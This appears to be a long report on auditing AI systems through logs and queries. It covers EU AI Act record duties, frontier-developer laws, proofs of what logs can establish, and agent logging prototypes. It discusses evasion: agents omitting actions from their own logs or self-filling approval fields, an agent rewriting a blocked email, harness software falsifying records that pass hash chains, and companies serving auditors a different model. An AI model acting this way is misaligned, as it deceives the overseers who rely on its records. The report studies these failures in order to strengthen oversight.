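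The draft would require the provider to decide how much traceability a system needs by examining how it could cause harm. If the harm is irreversible, the logs have to last until someone can identify and attribute it, which may take far longer than six months. The draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not happen. A system built on that definition could record that nobody approved a refusal, whereas an ordinary log would contain no entry for the missing approval.

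However, the draft defines traceability narrowly. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system operated like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. A credit model that discriminates against every applicant over 60 can pass that test if the version on the market does the same.

CEN's draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and would turn parts of it into requirements. That standard was itself a final draft in May 2026, and in September Zhao still described standards bodies as drafting guidance on logging and documentation.

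ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is already in use. It covers an organisation's management system for AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Its controls include technical documentation and event logs, at least while a system is in use, but an organisation may omit a control if it justifies doing so. An accredited body can certify a bank's management system, but the certificate does not show that the bank's credit model is accurate or that the log for a particular refusal exists. CEN is preparing a separate quality management standard for the AI Act, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not necessarily mean that a company meets the Act's requirements.

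In the United States, NIST has drafted one document on documentation, AI 300-1, and another on evaluation, AI 200-2. Zhao quotes the September 2026 version of AI 300-1 as covering "only documentation of AI datasets and models" and leaving whole systems to future work. For the refused loan, documentation of this kind would describe the model that produced the 580 and the data behind it, but not the bank's cut-off or its rules for overriding the model, which belong to the system around the model.

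The requirements for AI agents have a similar gap. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a draft on how agents obtain permission to act. It requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. According to Zhao, one of the seven holds the action that the agent requested, but none of the seven holds the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A company could therefore follow the draft and still be unable to tell from these records who received an email that its agent sent.

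### Example: a hiring system

Suppose a software company first sells a CV-ranking system on 3 January 2028, a month after the Annex III duties begin. On 10 March an employer uses it to rank 300 applicants and invites the top 30 to interviews. One applicant comes 212th, and a recruiter confirms her rejection. She suspects age discrimination. Under the EU rules, these records should exist:

| Record | Who holds it | What it should show | Minimum retention |
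|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Software company | Design choices, origin of the training data, accuracy for specific groups, signed test reports | Until 3 January 2038 |
| Instructions for use | Software company and employer | Intended purpose, expected accuracy, known risks, how to collect and read the logs | Until 3 January 2038 for the company's copy |
| Event log | Whoever controls it | Events of 10 March relevant to risk and monitoring | Until 10 September 2028 |
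| Monitoring data | Software company | How the system performs in use | No separate period |
| Assignment of oversight | Employer | Who had the competence and authority to overrule the ranking | None in Article 26 |
| Notice to applicants | Employer | That the employer used a high-risk system | None in Article 26 |
| **Unanswered question** | **Possibly nobody** | **Did the recruiter consider her application, or just accept the ranking?** | |

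An equality body could use these records to check whether the company found lower accuracy for older applicants in its tests. If it did, the documentation should include that result, and the company should have warned the employer in the instructions where appropriate. The body could also ask for a test in which the system ranks the same CVs with different dates of birth.

The recruiter's conduct is harder to establish. The Act requires employers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and it warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But only logs of remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified a result. A hiring log can therefore comply without the recruiter's name, and she may have confirmed the rejections in other software that the system does not log.

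The employer could answer the question by keeping more than the minimum records. Timestamps showing that the recruiter confirmed 270 rejections in nine minutes, or two seconds each, would be strong evidence that she had read none of them. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, warns that teams tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It says they instead need a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

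The software company assesses its own hiring tool and does not need anyone else's approval before selling it. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require an assessment by an independent body. A regulator may never read the hiring tool's documentation unless someone complains or the regulator chooses to inspect.

### When the responsible firm lacks the evidence

Providers and deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". This limit is reasonable, since a company can't store what it never receives. But modern systems often combine parts from several companies, so the evidence ends up spread across those companies.

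Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. They observe that business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs but omits the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds and any later processing. In the hiring case, the employer might have the CV and the rank of 212. The software company would have the prompt and the ranking rules, and a third company that runs the underlying language model would know which version answered on 10 March. If the third company has since replaced the model, the ranking may be impossible to reproduce.

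The 2026 amendments are meant to close this gap through contracts. A provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The amending regulation extended this rule to suppliers of AI models and made breaches punishable by fines. However, the parties decide what the agreement contains, and a small software company has little power to negotiate with a large model developer.

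Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must also inform the companies that build on these models. *Annex XII* of the EU AI Act lists what they must provide, starting with a description of the tasks the model is meant for and the systems it can be part of. This description helps a company decide whether to use the model, but it can't show what the model did with a particular CV.

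A company can take on a provider's duties without intending to. If an employer sets up an ordinary chatbot to screen CVs, it changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one and becomes the provider of the resulting system. It then has to write the technical documentation for a product it did not build. The chatbot's developer would normally have to hand over documents, disclose known failures and give access for testing, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer would have to fulfil all of a provider's duties with only the evidence it could obtain by contract or produce through its own tests.

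### Logs and data protection

A hiring log detailed enough for an audit also contains detailed personal data about rejected applicants. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary, and protect it from unauthorised access. The AI Act does not override these rules. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs as a baseline for deletion schedules, but this minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

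The conflict is sharpest in tests for bias. To find out whether a system ranks applicants from some ethnic groups lower, its provider needs to know or estimate their ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as specially protected data. The AI Act permits providers to use such data if no other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would do. The provider must strictly control and document access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

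An auditor who arrives a year later can therefore read the test report but can't repeat the test on the same data. Suppose the provider kept only the totals: the system recommended 360 of 1,200 applicants in one group and 160 of 800 in another. The auditor can confirm that the rates are 30% and 20%, and that the second group's rate is two-thirds of the first's. She can't check whether the provider assigned people to the right groups or left some applicants out. To check that, she would have to collect new data or have done the audit earlier.

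Public authorities must also delete data. Regulators may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face generally need permission from a court or an independent authority, and may ask for it up to 48 hours after starting. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They still have to document each use in the police file, so a supervisor can see that a search took place even after the data has been deleted.

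Organisations can reduce the conflict by applying different rules to different parts of the log. An employer could replace names with codes and keep the key in a separate system that only a few people can access. An investigator with a valid reason could then find the applicant's record, while an engineer looking for faults would see only codes. Destroying the key would protect applicants better, but nobody could easily find the record of the woman who came 212th. The employer could also keep the model version and the cut-off for years, since these identify nobody, and delete CVs much sooner.

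How long an employer should keep personal data in its records depends mainly on how long people have to complain. The GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data needed for a legal claim, so an employer has a good argument for keeping rejected applicants' records until the deadline for suing has passed. Deleting them after exactly six months could destroy the only evidence of discrimination, even though it may look like careful data protection.

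### State laws on frontier developers in the United States

Three US states take a different approach to frontier developers, the large companies that develop the most capable models. The states' laws focus on severe risks from these models, and the basic record they require is a document describing the company's own safety practices. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

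According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, New York's law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. California also requires published frameworks and protects whistleblowers, but it allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois's law is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required such audits of these developers.

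A published framework gives outsiders commitments they can check. If a developer promises to test before release whether each model could help someone develop biological weapons, a journalist can ask for the results, and a regulator can treat a skipped test as a broken promise. But the developer writes the framework and may not follow it, as Earnest allegedly did not follow its policy on certifying new lending criteria.

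An incident report contains facts about a real event, so it is harder to fill with statements of good intentions. It reaches the regulator only if the developer notices the incident and decides that it meets the legal definition, which is one reason whistleblower protection matters. Because deadlines are short, the first report will often be wrong or incomplete. The EU's AI Act also requires incident reports, generally within 15 days, but within ten days after a death and within two days for the most widespread cases. Providers may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation into the causes. Without this rule, an engineer who quickly repairs a dangerous fault may also destroy the evidence of what caused it.

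An audit can find problems that the developer has not noticed or would prefer not to report. The auditor can compare the framework with what employees did, even in a year without incidents. But audits are slower and more expensive than the other two measures, and a yearly visit may come months after a model's release. New York City already requires bias audits of some hiring tools, but compliance is weak. An Illinois auditor checking in 2028 whether a developer ran a promised test in 2027 will depend on the evaluation records that the developer saved at the time.

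## What records and queries can prove in principle

Some limits on what evidence can settle come from logic and statistics, so better engineering can't remove them. They apply both to a system's records and to its answers when an auditor tests it.

### Five things an audit has to establish

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions of auditability from the questions an auditor has to answer about an AI agent. Each question needs its own evidence, so a log can do well on four dimensions and fail on the fifth.

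| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | It shows that the agent queried a database, but not the query or the data that came back |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | It shows that the agent sent an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for the approval that the policy requires |
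| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It names the agent that called an outside service, but not the agent that assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit it without leaving a trace |

A log can list every action and still be nearly useless to an auditor. Suppose an agent takes ten actions that matter and its log has an entry for each, but each entry holds only one of the five fields needed to reconstruct the action. By the researchers' measures, the log has 100% coverage but only 20% fidelity.

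Circumstances can also change what an action means. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them. Such gaps are hard to measure because, when a log has no approval entry, nobody may have approved the email, or the software may have failed to record the approval. Marking the start and end of every phase may help distinguish the two cases, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

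The researchers grade evidence integrity on four levels: no protection, logs that only accept additions, logs with hash chains, and digitally signed logs that a third party can verify. The other four dimensions depend on evidence integrity. A company can't protect a log retroactively. If a bank signs its March log in November, the signature can reveal changes made after the signing in November, but not changes made before it.

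### How one missing field can block a verdict

A rule might require an agent to get a user's approval before it sends an email. An auditor who checks an email against this rule can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log does not contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable from a log if the rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains.

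The proof takes one step. By the researchers' definition, an auditor can decide a rule only if the log supplies every field the rule requires, so one missing field prevents a decision. The researchers admit that this is not a deep result, but its consequences are large. If a log has no approval field, an auditor cannot use it to determine whether any email had approval, who gave it, or whether it came in time, no matter how many entries the log contains.

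The definition is slightly too strict. For example, a rule might require every email to be approved and to stay inside the company, while the log has no approval field. If the log shows an outside recipient, the agent broke the rule whether or not the email was approved. But the rule is still undecidable under the definition, because a required field is missing. An auditor can avoid this problem by splitting the rule into two, one for approval and one for recipients.

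A bigger problem is that the proposition concerns only whether a field is present, so an agent can satisfy the rule by filling in its own approval field, even if no person approved anything.

### Claims that an auditor can check

Zhao addresses this problem by asking who wrote each record, and moves from single actions to claims about many. A claim such as "our agent is safe" can't be checked at all, because it does not specify what would count as evidence. For a claim about an agent to be auditable, someone must specify four things before the audit:

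- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Before they accept an engagement, financial auditors similarly ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence they need.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records include every relevant action, and they show that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

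Zhao illustrates this with invented records from a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", without specifying a policy, period or record. The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and identify the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. This claim is narrower than the firm's original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

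Three different systems keep the records. The agent logs what it sends, the authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs the deliveries. The table shows what an auditor can conclude from different pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step and let it email any address | The March claim is undecidable, because settings do not record emails |
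| On 4 March, the server logs a user's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logs delivery at 10:02:15. All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment | This email complied |
| On 6 March, the agent's chat window logs a confirmation and the gateway logs delivery to a press address. The server's complete log contains no matching grant | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
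| For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
| The gateway logs four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three | The fourth email is undecidable, because people may share the account |

The verdict depends on the email of 6 March. Someone may well have clicked "confirm" and meant to send it, and the verdict is consistent with that. But the confirmation was written by the agent's own interface, so it does not satisfy P-7, which requires a grant from the server.

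The auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping failure. She would be wrong to report the email with the lost log as a violation, because the server may have issued a grant and logged it in the missing hour. The fourth email has at least three possible explanations: the agent sent it by a route that bypassed its log, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the account. The gateway could settle this in future by recording which program sent each email.

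### Same records, different worlds

Even a careful auditor can't tell from the agent's log alone whether the log is complete. In one possible version of March, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions.

An auditor who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both versions. Since "supported" would be wrong in the version with three emails and "contradicted" would be wrong in the version with two, the only safe verdict is "undecidable". This argument fully proves Zhao's "same records" lemma, and it holds regardless of the auditor's skill or software.

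Three corollaries follow from the lemma:

- **Coverage.** If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, no sound method can find the claim supported.
- **Authorization.** If the independent records do not show that a person approved an action's recipient and attachment, the same records could exist in a world where nobody did. Again, no sound method can find the claim supported.
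- **Completeness.** Signatures and hash chains on the agent's log do not help, because an action that never entered the log changes neither.

Refuting the claim about March takes less evidence than supporting it. One unauthorised email refutes it, even if the auditor knows nothing about the others. To support it, she needs independent records that would have revealed any unauthorised email, and she must match every delivery to a grant. But refutation can also require complete records. To show that the 6 March email had no grant, she needs a server log that is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued one. If the firm had lost that log too, she could not have determined whether the email was authorised.

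These proofs hold within a model that makes four assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

We assume that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never invent one. The technology does not guarantee this. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the software that runs an agent add sentences to the agent's record that the model never wrote. The assumption matters for the email of 6 March because people may share the agent's account, so we rely on the agent's own log entry to tie the delivery to the agent.

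Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't change their records. In the example, the gateway and the server belong to the same firm as the agent. Their logs are independent if the auditor suspects only the team that runs the agent. A regulator who suspects the firm itself would need an outside record, such as the recipient's copy of the email.

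Attributing a logged approval to the account holder assumes that nobody else used the account. This assumption fails if, for example, a colleague approves the document at the account holder's unlocked computer. Even an approval by the account holder does not show that they read or understood the document.

Finally, the auditor must assume that no email can bypass the gateway to find the claim supported. Even if that is true, an agent could upload the same document to a public website. The upload would leave no trace at the gateway, and the claim about emails could still be true.

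### What a hash chain reveals

A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each log entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes its fingerprint and all later ones.

In a toy example, a bank logs three credit scores: 580, 640 and 610. Each score's fingerprint is the remainder when 31 times the previous fingerprint, plus the new score, is divided by 997. The chain starts from 7, so the fingerprint for 580 is the remainder of 31 × 7 + 580, which is 797. The fingerprint for 640 is the remainder of 31 × 797 + 640, which is 422.

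| Entry | Original log | Someone later changes 580 to 620 | The bank never logs the 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 580 → 797 | 620 → 837 | 580 → 797 |
| Second score | 640 → 422 | 640 → 665 | No entry |
| Third score | 610 → 731 | 610 → 288 | 610 → 392 |

If an administrator changes the 580 but not the fingerprints, they no longer match the entries. If he also recalculates the fingerprints, the new chain of 837, 665 and 288 is consistent. An auditor can then detect the change only if someone outside the administrator's control kept the original final fingerprint, 731. The auditor can also use this copy, called a checkpoint, to detect whether the last entry was deleted, since the shorter chain would still be consistent. In this toy example it is easy to find a different entry with the same fingerprint, but real systems use hash functions that make this infeasible.

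As the last column shows, a chain cannot reveal an entry that was never logged. If the bank never logs the 640, the fingerprints are 797 and 392 from the beginning. They are consistent, and a checkpoint of 392 would match them. Numbering the entries does not help if the log assigns the numbers, because the two logged entries would be numbered 1 and 2. A gap becomes visible if a separate system numbers the applications as they arrive, but this check relies on a record independent of the log.

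A hash chain also does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues made an agent's software falsify 28 records as it ran. All 28 passed verification by the software's own hash chain, but could be detected using a ledger kept outside the software.

### How many clean tests are enough

An auditor can answer only some questions by querying a model. *XAudit* (2022) calls a property testable if an auditor can determine it this way. Queries can show whether a credit model treats two groups differently, but not whether the bank had permission to use its training data.

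Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. After 300 clean tests, the auditor can rule out failure rates above about 1%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 clean tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same formula and gives 2,996 tests for a rate of one in 1,000.

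The bound means that if the true rate were higher, a run this long without failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. A single failure raises the total number of tests needed to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 to about 47,000. Even that rate may be too high for a widely used system. At that rate, an agent that sends a million emails a month would send 100 bad ones.

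If 1% of a log's entries are false and an auditor compares 300 random entries with an independent record, she has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false entry. If only one entry in 10,000 is false, her chance drops to 3%. A random sample of this size will therefore probably detect widespread falsification but miss a single altered loan decision.

An auditor who looks up each log entry in the independent record can find false entries but not missing ones. To find missing entries, the auditor has to sample events from the independent record and look for each one in the log.

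These calculations assume that the tests are independent and that the auditor recognises every failure. Thirty thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent tests. If her grading method catches only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound also applies only while the bank uses the version she tested, since an update can introduce new faults.

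### When tests do not resemble real use

The most important assumption is that test inputs resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow, although some owners drive in snow on almost every trip.

Suppose snow occurs on one test drive in 10,000 but on half of a customer's trips, and the car crashes on every snowy trip. The testers have a 90% chance of seeing no snow and no crash in 1,000 test drives. The formula would then give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. This is correct for the test conditions, but the car would crash on 50% of the customer's trips.

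Srivastava proves that no analysis of the results can fix this. Let *ε* be the share of tests with the dangerous condition, *δ* its share of real use, and *L* the amount by which it raises the failure rate. Consider a safe system and an unsafe one that behave identically except under that condition. After *m* random tests, any method of estimating the failure rate in real use will be wrong about at least one of them by an average of at least

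(*δL*/4) × (1 − *ε*)ᵐ

For the car this is about 11 percentage points, for the same reason as with the agent's log. The safe car and the unsafe car produce the same results in tests without snow.

The bound applies to testers who draw their tests at random and don't know what they are missing. A tester who suspects that snow is a problem can drive to where it is snowing and test there. Srivastava also studies testers who choose each test based on earlier answers, and proves that they cannot eliminate the error in the worst case. But the error the proof guarantees is far smaller, less than a hundredth of a percentage point with the numbers above, so the proof gives little reason to abandon such testing.

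A third, more troubling result is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there can be models that misbehave throughout real use but that no practical amount of black-box testing can distinguish from safe ones. The result doesn't show that any company has deployed such a model, and it assumes that testers lack information available where the system is used.

### When the company controls the answers

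In Europe, a large platform may have to provide a special interface for auditors. The answers they get through it are evidence about the company's system only if the interface connects to the same system that the public uses.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that serves a fair model to auditors and a discriminatory one to customers. An auditor with no other source gets the same answers she would get from an honest company with a fair model. If she sends more queries, she only learns more about the model served to auditors. The "same records" lemma applies here too, with the answers in place of the log.

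An auditor can detect manipulation by using a second source that the company does not control, even an imperfect one. In a simulation with census data, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries. The auditor had to infer people's gender from their names, and was right for 94.2% of them. The estimate of that accuracy must not come from the company, which could exaggerate the error rate to pass off its manipulation as ordinary noise.

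A company might also replace its model after an honest audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the new model must repeat the old one's answers, since the auditor could ask the same questions again. It proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random. With such a model, the answer about one applicant reveals nothing about the next. To rule out all misconduct, the auditor would have to test every possible input.

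Their assumption describes an extreme case. A bank wants its model to predict repayment, so an auditor who knows something about lending can rule out many models. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) represents this knowledge as the set of models the auditor can reasonably expect to find. This knowledge helps her detect manipulation, as long as the company does not know exactly what she expects.

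### What commitments and added access restore

If a company can see an auditor's questions, it may need to change only a few answers to pass. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 400 questions split equally between two groups, changing two answers can hide a gap of one percentage point.

Under one proposal, a company first answers many more questions than the auditor will check and commits to those answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers without revealing which. To be confident of passing, a dishonest company has to falsify answers throughout the larger set, which makes it easier to catch. In simulations, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection.

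The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main theorem gives a number of altered answers that would be enough for a company to pass the audit with high probability, but it does not rule out that fewer would be enough. To detect the alterations, the auditor still needs an independent source of true answers to a few questions, such as the company's public service. With a dataset in which the smaller group made up only 8% of the people, the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 such questions.

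Commitments can also reduce the auditor's workload. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies audits in which the company does most of the testing and the auditor checks a small part of it. Verifying a rate to within a margin *g* takes on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations by the company but only about 1/*g* by the auditor.

For a margin of one percentage point, the company might run 10,000 tests. If it overstates its success rate by one point or more, at least 100 of its reported results must be false. An auditor who reruns 300 tests at random then has a 95% chance of finding a false result, just as with the log.

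This works best when a computer generates the test inputs. A public lottery draw can select them after the company has fixed its model, so neither side can choose convenient cases, and any number of auditors can check the same results. The certificate then covers only the generated inputs, which may differ from real ones. If the inputs must come from real people, the auditor has to collect roughly 10,000 fresh cases, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no help from the company can substantially reduce that number in ordinary cases. Their method also assumes that the model stays fixed, so the guarantee does not hold if the company can change the model after seeing the test inputs.

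A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model, for example that the same committed model produced every answer. However, the company has to cooperate, and the proof can require a lot of computation. Secure hardware can also attest to which program ran, but auditors then have to trust the manufacturer.

White-box access helps auditors deal with rare conditions. If a probe of the model's internal activity can detect when the model enters a dangerous mode, the auditor can estimate how often it does so in real use without waiting for visible failures. Suppose the probe is right in 90% of cases where the mode is present and 90% of cases where it is absent. Under Srivastava's formula, about 62,000 samples of real use and as many test samples are then enough to estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points with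 95% confidence.

Much of the benefit comes from access to real use. An auditor could get the same precision without looking inside the model if she could see whether each of about 740 randomly chosen real uses ended in failure. The probe is therefore most useful where she can't observe those outcomes. The calculation also assumes that she knows how often the probe is wrong, which she can't measure without examples of the behaviour that her tests failed to produce.

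## Building trustworthy logs: prototypes and measurements

Several research groups have built logging systems for AI agents and measured their overhead and what they detect. Almost all are prototypes that their designers tested on small or artificial workloads. The office agent that sends emails for an employee can illustrate how the parts fit together, if we assume that a person must approve every external email with an attachment.

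### One email, step by step

The log has to start before an agent sends an email. In Aegis, a prototype that Nian and colleagues describe, a gate sits between the model and its tools. When the model proposes to send an email, the gate holds the call, extracts the text from its arguments, scans it for signs of risk, and checks the call against the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or marks it as pending until a person decides. The gate writes an entry in every case, so the log also includes emails that the agent tried and failed to send.

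Here the gate marks the call as pending, and a reviewer checks the recipient and the attachment before approving it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) recommend in *Agent Flight Recorder* that the approval be cryptographically signed to tie the reviewer to this exact action. Without a signature, anyone who can write to the log can forge an approval.

The gate then releases the call, and the recorder adds what ran and what came back. Each entry in the flight recorder has eight fields, filled in here with invented details:

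| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | Send email to customer 4471, attachment renewal.pdf |
| Policy evaluation | External email rule, version 3: ask a person |
| Human approval | A. Osei, 10:02:11, with the text she saw and her signature |
| Execution | Call to mail server, 10:02:14, customer 4471, renewal.pdf |
| Effects | Server accepted the message as number 88213 |
| Context provenance | Customer record 4471, with its fingerprint; live system |
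| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent program and the email tool |
| Delegation provenance | Request from the renewals agent, entry 1203 in its log; authority limited to renewals |

The intent and execution entries differ if the software changes the recipient after the model proposes the email. The designers leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between providers, it can contain private information, and some contracts may forbid logging it. Their list also lacks the language model's version and sampling settings, which an auditor would need in order to repeat the decision.

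The recorder adds the entry to a hash chain. It encrypts the contents and stores them separately, while the chain holds only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. The company can therefore give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand and keep the contents of the rest secret.

Separate storage also helps with the conflict between keeping logs and deleting personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a prototype that keeps keys and policies off the machine that runs the agent, makes expired contents unreadable but never deletes an entry. Auditors can therefore still verify the chain and see what the system decided. In the flight recorder, the company must also destroy the key from which it derived the individual keys, since it could otherwise recreate them. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies data protection law, partly because the remaining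 details may still identify someone.

An investigator handling a customer complaint has to find the right log entry. In a simulated attack, a keyword search of a plain log for the check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the prototype recorder's structured fields returned only the correct entry. The designers wrote the attack and the queries themselves, and they compared their recorder with a plain log instead of a mature logging product, so the size of the improvement means little.

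Such a log adds too little delay to justify doing without it. The gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The flight recorder took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 entries fill about 51 megabytes. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), another prototype, needed about 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call. The reviewer takes far longer. If she spends 30 seconds on each email, 1,000 emails take her more than eight hours.

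The gate's accuracy is less certain. It blocked all 48 attacks in its test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. By the formula for clean tests, 48 successes rule out a miss rate above about 6%, but only if the attacks, which the designers chose by hand, resemble real ones. The gate also records which agent made a call more reliably than who gave that agent its task, and it can check and record only the calls that pass through it.

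### The model's own history

The email's entry identifies the agent's program but does not explain how the company came to trust it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log for the life of the model itself. In one of their scenarios, a bank fine-tunes a language model, meaning that it trains an existing model further, to answer questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice and later learns that the mortgage does not suit his income. The bank would need entries like these:

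| Event | What the entry holds | What the investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset registered | Version, origin, number of rows, processing | Which past conversations shaped the advice |
| Fine-tuning | Code and dataset versions, settings, fingerprint of the new model | Exactly which model came out |
| Evaluation | Scores, scope of the tests, known limits | Whether anyone tested advice for people on low incomes |
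| Approval | Name, reasons, permitted uses, supporting documents | Who allowed the release, and for which customers |
| Deployment | Model version, prompt template, settings, user groups | What was running on the day of the conversation |

All entries share identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so the investigator can start from the day of the conversation and work back to the training data. Managers also enter waivers, which record who accepted a departure from normal controls and for how long. An industry could add rules that software can check, such as requiring approval before every deployment.

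Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version. It connects to common training software with a few lines of code, and managers enter their approvals in a separate tool. They have not yet studied how developers and auditors would use it. Its hash chain has no outside anchor, so an administrator with access to the whole file could rewrite the file.

The log also shows only the order of events. If complaints rise a week after the bank changes a prompt, the investigator knows which period to examine but not whether the prompt caused them. The log may also miss changes made by suppliers, because the company that provides the underlying model may patch or retrain it after the bank deploys it. The researchers suggest that suppliers publish signed references to their own logs, with model versions and fingerprints but no trade secrets. The bank could then detect a change if the supplier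 recorded it honestly.

### What existing agent software keeps

Nian and colleagues tried to measure how far public agent software falls short. They used a report from *Agent Audit* (2026), a scanner that checks an agent's Python code and configuration files for security flaws without running them. It reported 617 findings in six prominent open-source projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. An attacker who manipulates the model could use such tools to run commands or steal data.

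Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence about auditability. They argue that software with basic security flaws is unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit. That may be true on average, but if an attacker tricks an agent into deleting a file, the agent can still log the deletion accurately, and a project with no flaws may keep no log. The researchers call the count a conservative lower bound, but scanners also raise false alarms, and this one placed only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence tier.

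Dai and colleagues checked 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three keep a log that only accepts additions, but the agent's own software writes it. The other 13 keep no such log. These verdicts came from a language model that read the source code and quoted the relevant lines. A model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16. Human annotators checked a sample of the audit's other verdicts, but none of these.

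### A log that the agent's software does not write

The program that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the only record of what happened. Dai and colleagues produced their 28 falsified records with a harness called aider, which kept a hash chain over its own record. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced, but the hash chain flagged none of the 28 records.

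The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness, at two points that the harness could not avoid. One program logged every request to the model and every reply. Another logged every process that started and every file that changed. A simple comparison then worked in both directions:

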